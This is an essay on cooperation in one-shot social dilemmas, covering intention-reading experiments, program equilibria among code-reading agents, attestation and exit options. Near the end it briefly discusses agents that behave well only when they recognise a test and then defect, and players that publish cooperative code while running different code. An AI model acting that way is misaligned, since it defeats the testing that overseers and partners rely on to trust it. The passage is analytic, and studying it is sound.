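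Students differed in how likely they were to cooperate, so there was a difference to detect. In the first class, strong cooperators who were picked as partners cooperated in 17 of 20 games, while students who had never cooperated did so in 15 of 172. Myagkov and Orbell had expected the choices to be no better than guesses, and were surprised enough to repeat the experiment with the second class. They concluded that people who intended to defect were better at deceiving than others were at noticing.

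Only 13 students in one class and 14 in the other were strong cooperators, so the .23 and .21 come from six cases each. Myagkov and Orbell report no significance tests, and some of the results do not follow a steady trend. In the second class, students who had cooperated once or twice were the least likely to go unchosen, with a probability of .03. The safer conclusion is that the students showed no sign that they could pick out cooperators by looking at them.

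That alone counts against Gauthier's argument. In this experiment, players got 5 points each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, 8 for cheating and 0 for being cheated. About a quarter of the students cooperated at all in the opening games. If we treat those students as the constrained maximisers, the threshold for p/q is 4. The experiment didn't measure p and q directly, but students who favour defectors when choosing partners can hardly have a ratio above 1.

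Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan got a more encouraging result. In their experiments, strangers talked in small groups before playing a single prisoner's dilemma with each other in private, and their predictions of what the others would do were better than chance. Conversation gives people much more information than seeing a face across the room, and it lets them make promises, which Myagkov and Orbell's students could not do. Myagkov and Orbell accept that people may read each other better in ordinary life, but they add that their laboratory also gave defectors few chances to deceive anyone.

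So people seem to have some ability to read each other's intentions after talking, and perhaps none without it. But predicting better than chance only means the ratio is above 1. The running example requires at least 1.5, and much more where cooperators are scarce, so people could be good at spotting cheats and still not good enough for honesty to leave them better off than cheating.

### Pooling judgements

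Even a weak ability to read each other's intentions, called translucency, is enough to sustain cooperation if cooperators pool what they know about people and use it to keep defectors out. Spiekermann (2007) found this in *Translucency, assortation, and information pooling*, which studied one-off public goods games, where people decide whether to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. Computer simulations confirmed the result.

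An example shows why pooling helps. Suppose half of all newcomers to a group are cooperators and half are defectors, and members judge each newcomer correctly 60% of the time. Members play the game from the running example with each other, and outsiders earn nothing. If a single member decides whom to admit, 60% of the cooperators and 40% of the defectors get in. Counting those turned away, newcomers who cooperate then earn 0.48 on average, and those who defect earn 0.72.

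If eleven members judge each newcomer independently and the majority decides, the group will be right about 75% of the time, because six or more members are unlikely to make the same mistake. Three-quarters of the group end up being cooperators. A cooperative newcomer now expects a payoff of just over 0.9 and a defector less than 0.6, though no individual is any better at reading people. Voting makes the decisions more accurate, and exclusion creates assortment, meaning that the cooperators who get in mostly meet each other.

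This depends on the members making different mistakes. If a swindler has a face that everyone finds honest, eleven opinions are no more accurate than one. Members must also vote honestly, and any defectors already in the group may not. Pooling also reduces accuracy when members are wrong more often than right. If each were right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven would be right about 25% of the time, so a group as badly misled as Myagkov and Orbell's students appeared to be would be more accurate if it tossed a coin.

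### Believing that others can tell

Gauthier's argument depends on people actually being able to read each other's intentions, whereas Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, require only that people believe their own intentions can be read. In their model, a player intends to cooperate and thinks the partner will cooperate with probability β. The player also believes that if it switched to defecting, the partner would notice with probability α and then defect too.

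Cooperating costs c and brings in the benefit b with probability β, so it is worth βb − c. Defecting saves the cost, but the player now thinks the partner will cooperate only with probability (1 − α)β, so defecting is worth (1 − α)βb. Cooperation is at least as good when

αβb ≥ c.

In the running example, αβ must be at least 1/3, so a player who is 80% sure of the partner must also believe the chance of being noticed is at least about 42%. The condition has the same form as the one for records, δqb ≥ c, but here the player fears what the present partner will do rather than what a future one will do.

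The model fits several experimental findings. People cooperate more when the benefit is larger or the cost is smaller. In public goods games, they contribute more in larger groups, which fits the model because more people might notice a defection and stop contributing. If every dollar contributed pays each member 50 cents, αβ has to be at least 1/3 in a group of four but only 1/10 in a group of eleven.

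It also accounts for a result from the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky that Capraro and Halpern discuss. About 90% of people defected when they knew what the other player had chosen, and 63% when they didn't. A player who already knows the other's choice can no longer affect it by changing their own mind.

People in laboratory experiments usually play anonymously over computers, where others can't read their intentions. Capraro and Halpern argue that people still believe others can because they form this belief in everyday life, where it is often true, and carry it over to the laboratory. Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. Gilovich and colleagues found that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, and pictures of watching eyes make people more generous in some experiments.

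Nobody had measured α when Capraro and Halpern wrote, and they don't claim that theirs is the only explanation. A theory by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about the total payoff and about whoever ends up worst off, predicts the same patterns in these games. If Capraro and Halpern are right, people could go on cooperating even if others couldn't read their intentions at all, because someone who always cooperates never finds out whether the other player would have noticed a switch. A player who defects undetected may lower their estimate of α, and if it falls below 1/3 in the running example, no amount of confidence in the partner would make cooperation worthwhile.

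## What changes when agents can read each other's code?

Gauthier's argument doesn't rule out an agent that looks trustworthy and then changes its mind at the last moment. A computer program can't depart from its code, so a partner who reads the code may be able to work out what the program will do. This makes cooperation possible in a single game between strangers, although it is tricky to arrange when each program's move depends on the other's.

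Game theorists model agents that can read each other's code as players in a program game. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code as input and cooperates or defects on the player's behalf. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988) and Ariel Rubinstein (1998) had already studied the same situation.

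### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest solution is a program that compares its partner's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects if they differ. In the running example, two players who both submit this program earn 2 each. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 0. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium even if the programs play only once.

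Cooperating only with an exact copy of one's own program is also very fragile. In AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist points out that an extra space in one program is enough to break it. Writing one program as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" also breaks it, even though the meaning is the same. Both programs then defect and earn 0. Players who talk beforehand can agree on the exact text, but players who write their programs independently will hardly ever produce the same one.

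Looser checks of a program's text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

A more robust program would respond to what its partner does, regardless of how the partner's code is written. It could try to prove that the partner will cooperate, or run the partner's program to find out.

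### Cooperating on proof

In 2014, Mihály Bárász and co-workers studied programs that use mathematical logic to reason about each other. The basic design searches for a proof that its partner will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. No partner can exploit this program as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only with partners that will cooperate with it.

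It is less obvious what two of these programs do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require proving that the other can prove that the first will, and so on without end. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen. Around 95% predicted that the programs would fail to find a proof and would defect.

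In fact they cooperate. The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which applies to statements that would be true if there were a proof of them. "Both programs cooperate" is such a statement, because if there is a proof of it, both programs will find it and cooperate. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence S that means "if S has a proof, both programs cooperate".
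2. Suppose S has a proof. Then there is also a proof that S has a proof, since proofs can be checked step by step. Combining this with S itself gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. The programs would find that proof and cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate.
4. Step 3 is the sentence S, so the argument up to this point is a proof of S.
5. Since S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

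Bárász and co-workers assumed that programs could search for proofs forever. Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a fixed length, and so always reach a decision. The argument still works if the limit is high enough to fit the whole proof.

Searching for a proof by going through every possible string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that programs could try likely proofs first, and would finish almost immediately if they started with the argument above. In 2022 it was still an open question whether two such programs could run on an ordinary computer.

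### Cooperating by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a simpler design. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its partner's code. Otherwise, it runs its partner's program with its own code as the input and copies the resulting move.

The ε keeps two of these programs from simulating each other forever, because each program in the chain of simulations has a probability ε of cooperating outright and ending the chain. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates, the one simulating it copies that move, and so on back to the two real programs, which both cooperate.

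A program that always defects earns 3 when its partner cooperates outright and 0 otherwise, so it averages 3ε, or 0.15. A program that always cooperates earns 2. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. For each 1% increase in how often a program defects, its partner defects (1 − ε)% more often. Defecting saves 1 and the partner's defection costs 3, so it doesn't pay as long as

3(1 − ε) ≥ 1, or ε ≤ 2/3.

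This is the condition for cooperation in a repeated game, with 1 − ε in place of the continuation probability δ. As Oesterheld notes, the program resembles tit for tat. But the earlier rounds are only simulated, so the players need to meet only once.

The table shows what each design earns on average against different partners in the running example, with ε = 0.05 and a high enough limit on proof length.

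| Program | Partner always defects | Partner always cooperates | Exact copy | Reworded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates only with exact copies** | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Cooperates on proof** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Cooperates by simulation** | −0.05 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Programs of different designs can also cooperate with each other, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) discusses. Suppose one program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and the other simulates the first and copies its move. If there were a proof that the simulating program will cooperate, the first program would cooperate, and so the simulating program would too. Because a proof that it cooperates would guarantee that it does, Löb's theorem applies again.

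### What code offers that a record does not

A record can only deter an agent that has future partners to lose. With records, cooperation required δqb ≥ c, which is impossible when δ is zero, however visible the record is. Programs that read each other's code can cooperate even if they play only one game, without knowing each other's past behavior or having the option to leave.

Reading code also avoids the problem that punishing a defector can look like defection. A partner who can read Ana's code only has to work out how she will treat them, and doesn't need to know whether she defected on Ben or why.

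Reading code shares one weakness with records. Unconditional cooperators can spread until defectors do better than everyone else. When a share s of the population cooperates only on proof and the rest cooperate unconditionally, a constant defector averages 3(1 − s), which is more than 2 when s is below a third.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations of eight programs using the payoffs of the running example. Programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, usually with a mix of proof-based cooperators, unconditional cooperators and a program version of tit for tat. With ten programs, 97.5% of populations did.

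A stricter program could limit the number of unconditional cooperators by exploiting them, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does. Bárász and co-workers' PrudentBot, for example, cooperates with other proof-based programs but defects against those that cooperate with everybody. Critch and colleagues suggest that it might drive out unconditional cooperators, leaving defectors with nobody to exploit. They leave open whether a version of PrudentBot with a limited proof search exists.

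### Which bargain do the programs reach?

Mutual cooperation is only one of many program equilibria. Constant mutual defection is another, as in repeated games. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any average payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, provided each player gets at least what it could secure against a partner trying to punish it. That minimum is 0 in the running example.

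So an equilibrium can be very unequal. Suppose Ben's program defects 60% of the time against a program that always cooperates with it, and always defects against any other. Ana's program always cooperates with Ben's exact program and defects against everything else. Ana earns 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 on average, and Ben earns 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6. Either of them would get at most 0 by submitting a different program.

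If Ben can publish his program first and commit to it, Ana has to choose between earning 0.2 and 0. But Ana may try the same thing, and if both publish greedy programs at once, neither accepts the other's terms and both earn 0. Reading code makes offers and threats believable, but it doesn't determine which offer the players should accept.

Duclaux and colleagues' simulations give some reason for optimism, because no population with full access to code settled on mutual defection. But none of their eight programs demanded a larger share for itself, so the simulations can't show whether fair bargains would win.

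### Programs that surprise their designers

Two programs that each cooperate unless they can prove the other will defect end up defecting on each other. A proof that both will defect would make them do so, and by Löb's theorem this means that such a proof exists. The same theorem leads two programs to cooperate if each defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate. The first rule seems more generous, and a program that follows it never exploits anybody, since it defects only on partners that really will defect. But Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to open their inner workings to each other should first adopt the second, stricter rule.

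They also conjectured that the strict program exploits the generous one, and Duclaux and colleagues proved this for a particular proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the strict program turns it into the generous one, and the proof system treats the two words alike, so the programs must make opposite moves when they meet. The strict program can't be exploited, so it defects and earns 3, while the generous program cooperates and loses 1.

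The generous program cooperates because its search for a proof of defection fails. The strict program can't prove within its own limit that this search will fail, so it defects by default, not because it has a rule for exploiting generous partners. Proving that no proof exists within a limit can take more space than the limit allows. For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues could not settle some of the other pairings. Even if all of these went the other way, 95.9% of the populations in their main simulation would still reach full cooperation.

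Even specialists get these games wrong. Critch and colleagues set an exercise, marked as easy, about a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my partner defects". They answered that it would cooperate with a partner that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program defects would also prove the statement and make the program defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the program does defect, even though its partner always cooperates.

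Proof-based cooperation can still be reliable once someone has worked out what the programs do. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a computer language for verifying proofs. But people who deploy such programs would need to do this kind of analysis beforehand rather than rely on plausible intuitions about which program is nicer.

### Simulating several partners

Simulation becomes harder when there are more than two players. If each of three programs simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, the number of simulations tends to grow at every step. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show that when ε is below a half, the chance that the simulations ever finish is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5% at ε = 0.05.

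In their solution, each program decides at the start how many rounds of simulation to run. It then adjusts the random numbers it passes to the programs it simulates so that they run fewer rounds, which guarantees that the simulations end. If all the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any outcome in which every player gets more than the minimum it could secure for itself.

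Without shared random numbers, agents cannot achieve some outcomes. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates who stole 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Hiring a lawyer can enforce an equal split, worth 9 each after costs, but only if two pirates do it.

The punishment works only if the other two pirates detect the theft at the same time. A pirate can limit its thefts to times when its program happens to run many rounds of simulation, and the others will notice only if their programs run even more. Because each program picks its number of rounds separately, often only one of the others will notice, and a lawyer hired by one pirate alone is useless. To deter every such theft, each pirate would usually have to run more rounds than the others, which is impossible. Cooper and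 colleagues prove that no program of this kind, however it arranges its simulations, can guarantee full cooperation among the pirates.

This problem doesn't arise in the running example, even with more players, because each player's choice changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. In games like this, one player's punishment works without help from another, and Cooper and colleagues show that separate random numbers are enough.

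### Seeing only part of a program

Most agents know something about each other but cannot read everything. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability for each program its partner might be. They prove that if players can always change what their program does without changing what the partner sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Cooperation therefore depends on whether the visible part of a program would look different if the program cheated.

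They then varied how much their eight programs could see. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that it would cooperate with that partner under full visibility. One kind of signal was based on how similarly programs behaved, and another on how similar their code was.

Cooperation appeared suddenly once the signals were informative enough. When programs required 80% confidence and received signals about behaviour that removed 47% of the uncertainty about who the partner was, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Programs that required 50% confidence needed signals that removed 14% of the uncertainty, or 7% if the signals were about code, and programs that required certainty needed signals that removed all of it.

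The low thresholds probably depend on there being only eight programs to tell apart. A defector who could write any program might copy nearly all of a cooperator's code and change only the final move. A signal based on code similarity would then barely differ between the two, so a single changed character could let the defector pass as a cooperator. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves have the opposite problem, because a single changed character stops them from cooperating.

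Players may also have good reasons to keep some information private. A firm's program might contain its trade secrets or the lowest price it would accept, and a partner could use this information against it. In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton let programs commit to revealing private information only under certain conditions. They adapt Oesterheld's simulation program so that a player can offer to share private information with partners who will share theirs.

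### Is the published code the code that runs?

A player could publish a cooperative program and secretly run one that defects. In the running example, this earns 3 if nobody notices. If the partner detects the switch with probability s and defects in response, the cheater earns 3(1 − s) on average, compared with 2 for running the published program. So partners must detect at least a third of switches to make honesty worthwhile.

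Hardware attestation is one way for an agent to show a partner that it is running the code it published. Some processors have a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, designed so that even the computer's owner can't tamper with a program running inside it. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key. The partner can then check that the fingerprint matches the published code.

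*NDAI Agreements* (2025) uses trusted execution environments for a related problem, in which a buyer can't judge an idea without seeing it but could steal it once they have. Software agents for the two sides bargain inside the sealed environment. A cryptographic proof could instead show that the idea has a particular property and reveal nothing else. But the buyer might not think to ask about the property that matters, and learning that an idea has a certain property may already be valuable. A program game seems better suited to such proofs, because a partner needs to know only whether the program will cooperate with it.

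Attestation requires agents to trust the makers of the hardware. It also doesn't stop an owner from running an honest program in the sealed area, ignoring its output and defecting, unless the program's move goes directly into the game.

Blockchains solve both problems for some transactions. On Ethereum, many computers run each smart contract's code and check that their results match, and the contract itself transfers the money. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) gives these contracts as an example of programs that can look at each other. This works when the whole game takes place on the blockchain, but a contract to deliver a sofa still depends on somebody delivering it.

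### When reading the code is not enough

A reader may learn very little even from genuine code. A neural network's behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical weights rather than written rules, so reading the weights doesn't show what the network will do. Anyone who has the weights can run the network, but Cooper and colleagues note that proving something about its output may be difficult or impossible. A program that requires proof of cooperation will therefore defect against a neural network it can't analyse, even one that would have cooperated.

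Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it rewards agents for making their cooperation easy to verify. They also argue that agents might get the same results without formal logic, as long as they can draw conclusions from their beliefs and reason about how they reached them. The agents don't need to be certain of each other's moves either. If two programs each cooperate with probability 0.9 after proving that the other will cooperate with at least that probability, both cooperate at least 80% of the time. But this still requires a proof about the probability, which is no easier to get from a neural network.

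An agent that can simulate its partner doesn't need to understand the partner's weights. In Oesterheld's design, the partner's program receives the same code as input in the simulation as in the real game, so it can't tell the two apart and behave well only when simulated. But simulation requires running a large network repeatedly, about 20 times per game at ε = 0.05 if both agents use this design.

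Outside this idealised game, a test may look different from the real interaction. An agent that recognises a test can cooperate during it and defect afterwards, which would earn it 3 from a partner that relies on the result. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters cheating only if the agent can't tell the difference. They expect mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks, to help agents recognise aspects of one another that they could base decisions on.

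## How can defectors lose by playing less often?

An agent that cannot see its partner's record or code can still refuse to deal with that partner again. Tullock warned in 1985 that an uncooperative trader may therefore run out of partners. As Myagkov and Orbell summarise his argument, when people can leave an exploitative partner and look for a better one, everybody has a reason not to cheat and to advertise that they don't.

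Avoiding a defector is easier to arrange than punishing one. In the running example, a cooperator who turns down a known defector gets 0 instead of −1, so it would refuse even if it didn't care about deterring anybody. It also never has to defect, so its own record shows no defections.

### When both sides have to agree

Suppose agents meet in pairs at random, and each pair plays a single game only if both agree to it. If either declines, both get 0. A share h of the population are cooperators, who agree to play in a proportion a of their meetings. The rest are defectors, who agree in a proportion d. Two cooperators then play with probability a², and a cooperator and a defector play with probability ad. On average, a meeting is worth

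2ha² − (1 − h)ad

to a cooperator and

3had

to a defector, who earns nothing from other defectors whether they play or not.

Suppose half the population are cooperators, who agree to play 90% of the time, and half are defectors, who agree 30% of the time. Two cooperators play in 81% of their meetings, and a cooperator and a defector in 27%. A cooperator averages 0.5 × 0.81 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.27 × 1 = 0.675 per meeting, and a defector averages 0.5 × 0.27 × 3 = 0.405. Defectors earn more per game, 2.25 to the cooperators' 1.25, but they play in only 18% of their meetings, while cooperators play in 54%.

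If defectors agreed 90% of the time too, they would average 1.215 and cooperators only 0.405. The two do equally well when

d/a = 2h/(1 + 2h).

When h is one half, this ratio is also one half. Cooperators agree 90% of the time, so defectors fall behind if they agree less than 45% of the time. The table shows how this break-even rate changes with the share of cooperators, with their agreement rate held at 90%.

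| Share of cooperators (h) | Defectors fall behind if they agree less often than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 58% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 15% |

Where cooperators are scarce, they do better than defectors only if defectors are very reluctant to play, because cooperators find few good partners and lose something to each defector they play. Being more cautious with everybody doesn't help cooperators, because if they agreed to half as many games, the break-even rate for defectors would also halve.

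The payoffs also don't depend on which side refuses to play. If defectors wanted to play as often as cooperators do, but cooperators agreed to only 30% of games with defectors, the two would still play each other 27% of the time. So defectors may play less because they choose to stay out or because others keep them out.

### Expecting others to be like oneself

On the face of it, defectors should be keener to play than cooperators. *Trust, Social Categories, and Individuals* (Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea, 1994) gives an example in which two cooperators gain 2 each and two defectors lose 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gains 6 and the cooperator loses 4. Anyone who stays out gets 0. A player who thinks the partner is 60% likely to cooperate expects to lose 0.4 by playing and cooperating, and to gain 3.2 by playing and defecting. Someone who intends to cooperate should play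 only if the partner is more than two thirds likely to cooperate, while someone who intends to defect needs only a likelihood above one seventh.

Orbell and Dawes (1991), in *A “Cognitive Miser” Theory of Cooperators Advantage*, suggested that defectors offer to play less often than cooperators because they expect less cooperation from other people. A cognitive miser saves mental effort by using rules of thumb, and the rule here is to assume that a partner will do what you are about to do yourself. Cooperators therefore expect mutual cooperation and offer to play, while defectors expect mutual defection and see little point in playing. Cooperators make more offers, and other cooperators are the most likely to accept them, even though nobody can tell cooperators from defectors.

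Orbell and Dawes argue that the rule can also be justified in Bayesian terms, as a reasonable way to learn from evidence. Someone who knows only their own choice still has one observation about the population. If they initially considered every possible share of cooperators equally likely, they should now estimate the chance that the next person cooperates at two thirds if they cooperate themselves, or one third if they defect.

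In the running example, that difference isn't quite enough to make cooperators keener to play. The cooperator expects 3 × 2/3 − 1 = 1 from playing, and the defector also expects 3 × 1/3 = 1. Cooperators are keener only if their estimate exceeds the defectors' by more than 1/3. With estimates of 80% and 20%, cooperators expect 1.4 and defectors expect 0.6. But a defector in the running example never earns less than 0, so even these pessimistic defectors should play unless they can earn more than 0.6 by staying out. Projection therefore keeps defectors away only if it is strong and a bad game is worse for them than not playing.

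Orbell and Dawes also say that their theory holds only under certain conditions, and that cooperation needs an "initial kick" from some other mechanism. One reason is that when only one agent in ten cooperates, defectors have to be six times as reluctant to play as cooperators, as the table above shows. With that kick, they argue, cooperation could evolve in large, mobile societies where people never meet again, retaliation is no use, and contagion is far too slow.

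### What happened when people could stay out

Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, tested the idea by comparing people who had to play single prisoner's dilemmas with people who could decline. When people could decline, total earnings were higher and cooperators did better relative to defectors. Orbell and Dawes attribute this to cooperators being more willing to play, not to any ability to recognise and avoid defectors.

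In their 1994 study with Schwartz-Shea, which had the same two conditions, eighteen groups had to play every game and another eighteen could opt out of any of them. Each group had six people, mostly students, who sat facing one another around a large room. They had each just earned $20 for filling in a questionnaire and had put the money in a plastic bag on a table in the middle. Without talking, each person made one decision about each of the other five, with payoffs that differed from game to game. Anyone who exploited all five others would double their $20, and anyone exploited by all five would lose it.

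People who had to play cooperated about 45% of the time. Those who could opt out agreed to play about two thirds of the time, and cooperated in about 55% of the games they agreed to. (These are simple averages of the figures for men and women.) If 45% of the people who could opt out also intended to cooperate, cooperators must have agreed to about 80% of games and defectors to about 55%. This inference is rough, because being able to opt out may have changed some people's minds about cooperating.

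With the running example's payoffs, those rates would give cooperators about 0.34 per meeting and defectors 0.59, compared with 0.35 and 1.35 if everybody had to play. This suggests that optional entry would close about three quarters of the gap, but only because defectors would play fewer games, not because cooperators would be any better off.

The 1994 study mainly tested whether people used a partner's sex to decide whom to play with. Participants who could opt out thought that women in general had about a 60% chance of cooperating, and men in general a 32% to 42% chance. Yet they were about as willing to play with the men in the room as with the women, so they weren't using this visible trait to decide whether to play. They were right not to, because men and women cooperated at statistically indistinguishable rates.

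The rise in total earnings depends on the payoffs from games with defectors. In the running example, a game between a cooperator and a defector still creates a total of 2, so the pair loses by declining it. With half the population cooperating, an average meeting is worth 1 to each player if everybody has to play, but only 0.54 at the acceptance rates of 90% and 30%. In the 1994 experiment, mutual defection cost each player between $1 and $5, and in two of the five games a cheat gained $5 while the victim lost $7. A group can gain much more easily by declining games like these.

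In a later experiment, optional entry did not raise contributions. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, gave pairs of students 20 tokens each to keep or put into a shared account. Each student got 60 points if both kept everything and 80 if both contributed everything. Students who had to take part contributed 22% of their tokens on average. Others could take 61 points instead of playing, and the game went ahead only if both wanted to play. Those who played also contributed 22%.

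The outside option may have been too low to tempt many students, since 86% chose to play. Nosenzo and Tufano therefore repeated the experiment with an outside option of 70 points, and half the students stayed out. Those who played still contributed about 22%, and slightly more than half of them contributed nothing.

Nosenzo and Tufano had used an earlier game to measure how cooperative each student was, and asked the students how many others they thought would cooperate. Cooperators expected more cooperation from others, as the theory assumes. But neither the students' own cooperativeness nor their optimism seemed to affect whether they entered. This conflicts with Orbell and Dawes's assumption that expectations affect entry. The experiments differ in many ways, and Nosenzo and Tufano don't claim to know which difference explains the results. Still, it seems risky to rely on defectors to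 keep themselves out.

### Partners who leave

Defectors may also play less because others refuse to play with them. Vanberg and Congleton (1992), in *Rationality, Morality, and Exit*, studied this with a computer simulation modelled on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which programs played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against each other. In their version, programs could also leave a partner. Their "moral program" never defected but left any partner that defected on it. It did well against a variety of other programs, including tit for tat.

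Vanberg and Congleton argue that it can be rational to be moral, provided that we compare general ways of behaving instead of single choices and that players are free to leave. Gauthier had tried to answer the question of whether morality is rational with constrained maximisers, which have to judge a partner before the game. The moral program only has to detect that its partner has just defected.

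Leaving a defector can earn more than retaliating. Suppose half the agents looking for a partner start by cooperating, and the other half always defect and never leave. A pair that nobody leaves lasts five rounds on average. Tit for tat and the moral program both earn an average of 10 from a cooperative partner and lose 1 to a defector in the first round. Tit for tat then spends an average of four more rounds with the defector, earning nothing, while the moral program leaves to find another partner. Both programs therefore earn an average of 4.5 per partner, but tit for tat takes five rounds on average to do so, or 0.9 a round. The moral program takes three, so it earns 1.5 a round if it finds each new partner at once.

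A program's success in a simulation depends on which other programs are in it, so the moral program may have succeeded partly because of the rivals Vanberg and Congleton chose. Graser and colleagues avoided this problem by letting strategies evolve through random mutation and selection. Across a wide range of benefits and continuation probabilities, average cooperation was 42% higher when agents could leave. The exact figure depends on the range, but the option to leave did not reduce cooperation at any point in it. The increase was partly due to assortment, since agents who stay with reliable partners end up with partners like themselves.

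Leaving after a single defection may be hasty. *Using an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Exit Option to Study Alliance Behavior* uses a tournament and simulation to study how a firm should treat an ally that behaves opportunistically. The results favoured giving the ally a second chance, then deciding whether to stay based on how good the next best alternative was. A firm with no other suitable ally gives up a lot by leaving.

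Cooperation can also benefit from agents who don't play at all. *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2020) adds "exiters", who take a small payoff instead of risking exploitation, to a population of cooperators and defectors. In the running example, an exiter gets 0.2, while a defector surrounded by other defectors gets 0. Exiters can therefore spread where cooperation has collapsed, leaving defectors with fewer victims. In the model, exiters helped cooperation flourish when anybody could meet anybody and agents also used direct or indirect reciprocity. They helped less when agents interacted only with their neighbours on a network. There the population cycled, with cooperators, defectors and exiters each gaining ground at the expense of one of the others.

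### Do the cooperators leave first?

If people are free to leave a group, cooperators might leave while defectors stay, because defectors do better than cooperators inside the group and both would get the same outside it. Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1984) set out and tested this objection in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*

Suppose 40% of a group cooperate and members are paired at random to play the running example. Cooperators average 0.2 a game and defectors 1.2. If people can earn 0.5 elsewhere, a self-interested cooperator should leave and a self-interested defector should stay. Each cooperator who leaves lowers the share of cooperators, and with it the payoffs of those who remain. Once fewer than one member in six cooperates, defectors also earn less than 0.5 and have reason to leave, but by then few cooperators are left to exploit.

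The experiments did not support this. Cooperators left no more often than defectors, and there was some evidence that defectors were more likely to leave. Cooperators were more optimistic about how much others would cooperate if they stayed, but Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons rejected this as the explanation. Their data suggested that cooperators often stayed when leaving would have earned them more, because of the same ethical feeling or concern for the group that had presumably led them to cooperate.

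This fits poorly with the theory Orbell put forward with Dawes in 1991, in which cooperators take part because they expect others to cooperate. In the 1984 account, conscience keeps them in the group even when they would earn more by leaving. Both may be true, because deciding whether to join strangers is different from deciding whether to abandon people you have been helping. But defectors can go on exploiting cooperators who stay out of loyalty, so the group holds together without defection becoming any less profitable.

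### How far the play rate has to fall

Refusals hurt a defector only if it can't easily replace the games it loses. If half of all traders turn it away but it can approach twice as many, it plays as often as before. Leaving also can't keep the moral program from ever playing a defector, because the program always plays at least one game with a new partner. To refuse that game too, it would have to recognise a defector beforehand, and Myagkov and Orbell's students showed no sign that they could.

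Being left therefore hurts a defector because it has to spend time finding a new partner. Suppose a lone defector lives among agents that all use the moral program. Every partner leaves it after one round, in which the defector earns 3. Cooperators stay together for five rounds on average and earn 10 each in total. If everybody takes w rounds to find a new partner and earns nothing while looking, a cooperator averages 10/(5 + w) per round and the defector averages 3/(1 + w). The defector earns less per round than the cooperators when w is more than 5/7. With a wait of one round, cooperators earn about 1.67 per round and the defector earns 1.5.

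If agents earned 1 for each round they spent waiting, the defector would fall behind only if the wait were longer than 1.67 rounds. If it could find a new victim immediately, it would earn 3 per round while cooperators earned 2, no matter how many partners had left it.

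## What stops a defector from leaving and starting again?

If nobody has to wait for a new partner, defect-and-run earns 3 a round while cooperators earn 2. Universal cooperation from the first meeting is therefore not an equilibrium when agents can leave freely and know nothing about each other's past. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2025) prove a general version of this for games in which players can leave, in *Conventions in Repeated Games with Endogenous Separation*. If everyone follows the same equilibrium strategy, the most a partner could earn against that strategy's first move can't exceed the highest payoff two players can each get by making the same move. In the running example, cooperating first fails this test because a partner could earn 3 against it, while two players making the same move get at most 2 each. Defecting first passes because a partner can earn at most 0 against it.

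If a defector can leave and start again with a new partner, tit for tat cannot sustain cooperation, and neither can Vanberg and Congleton's moral program unless new partners take time to find. If agents never have to wait, something else has to put defectors who start again at a disadvantage.

### A bad start to every partnership

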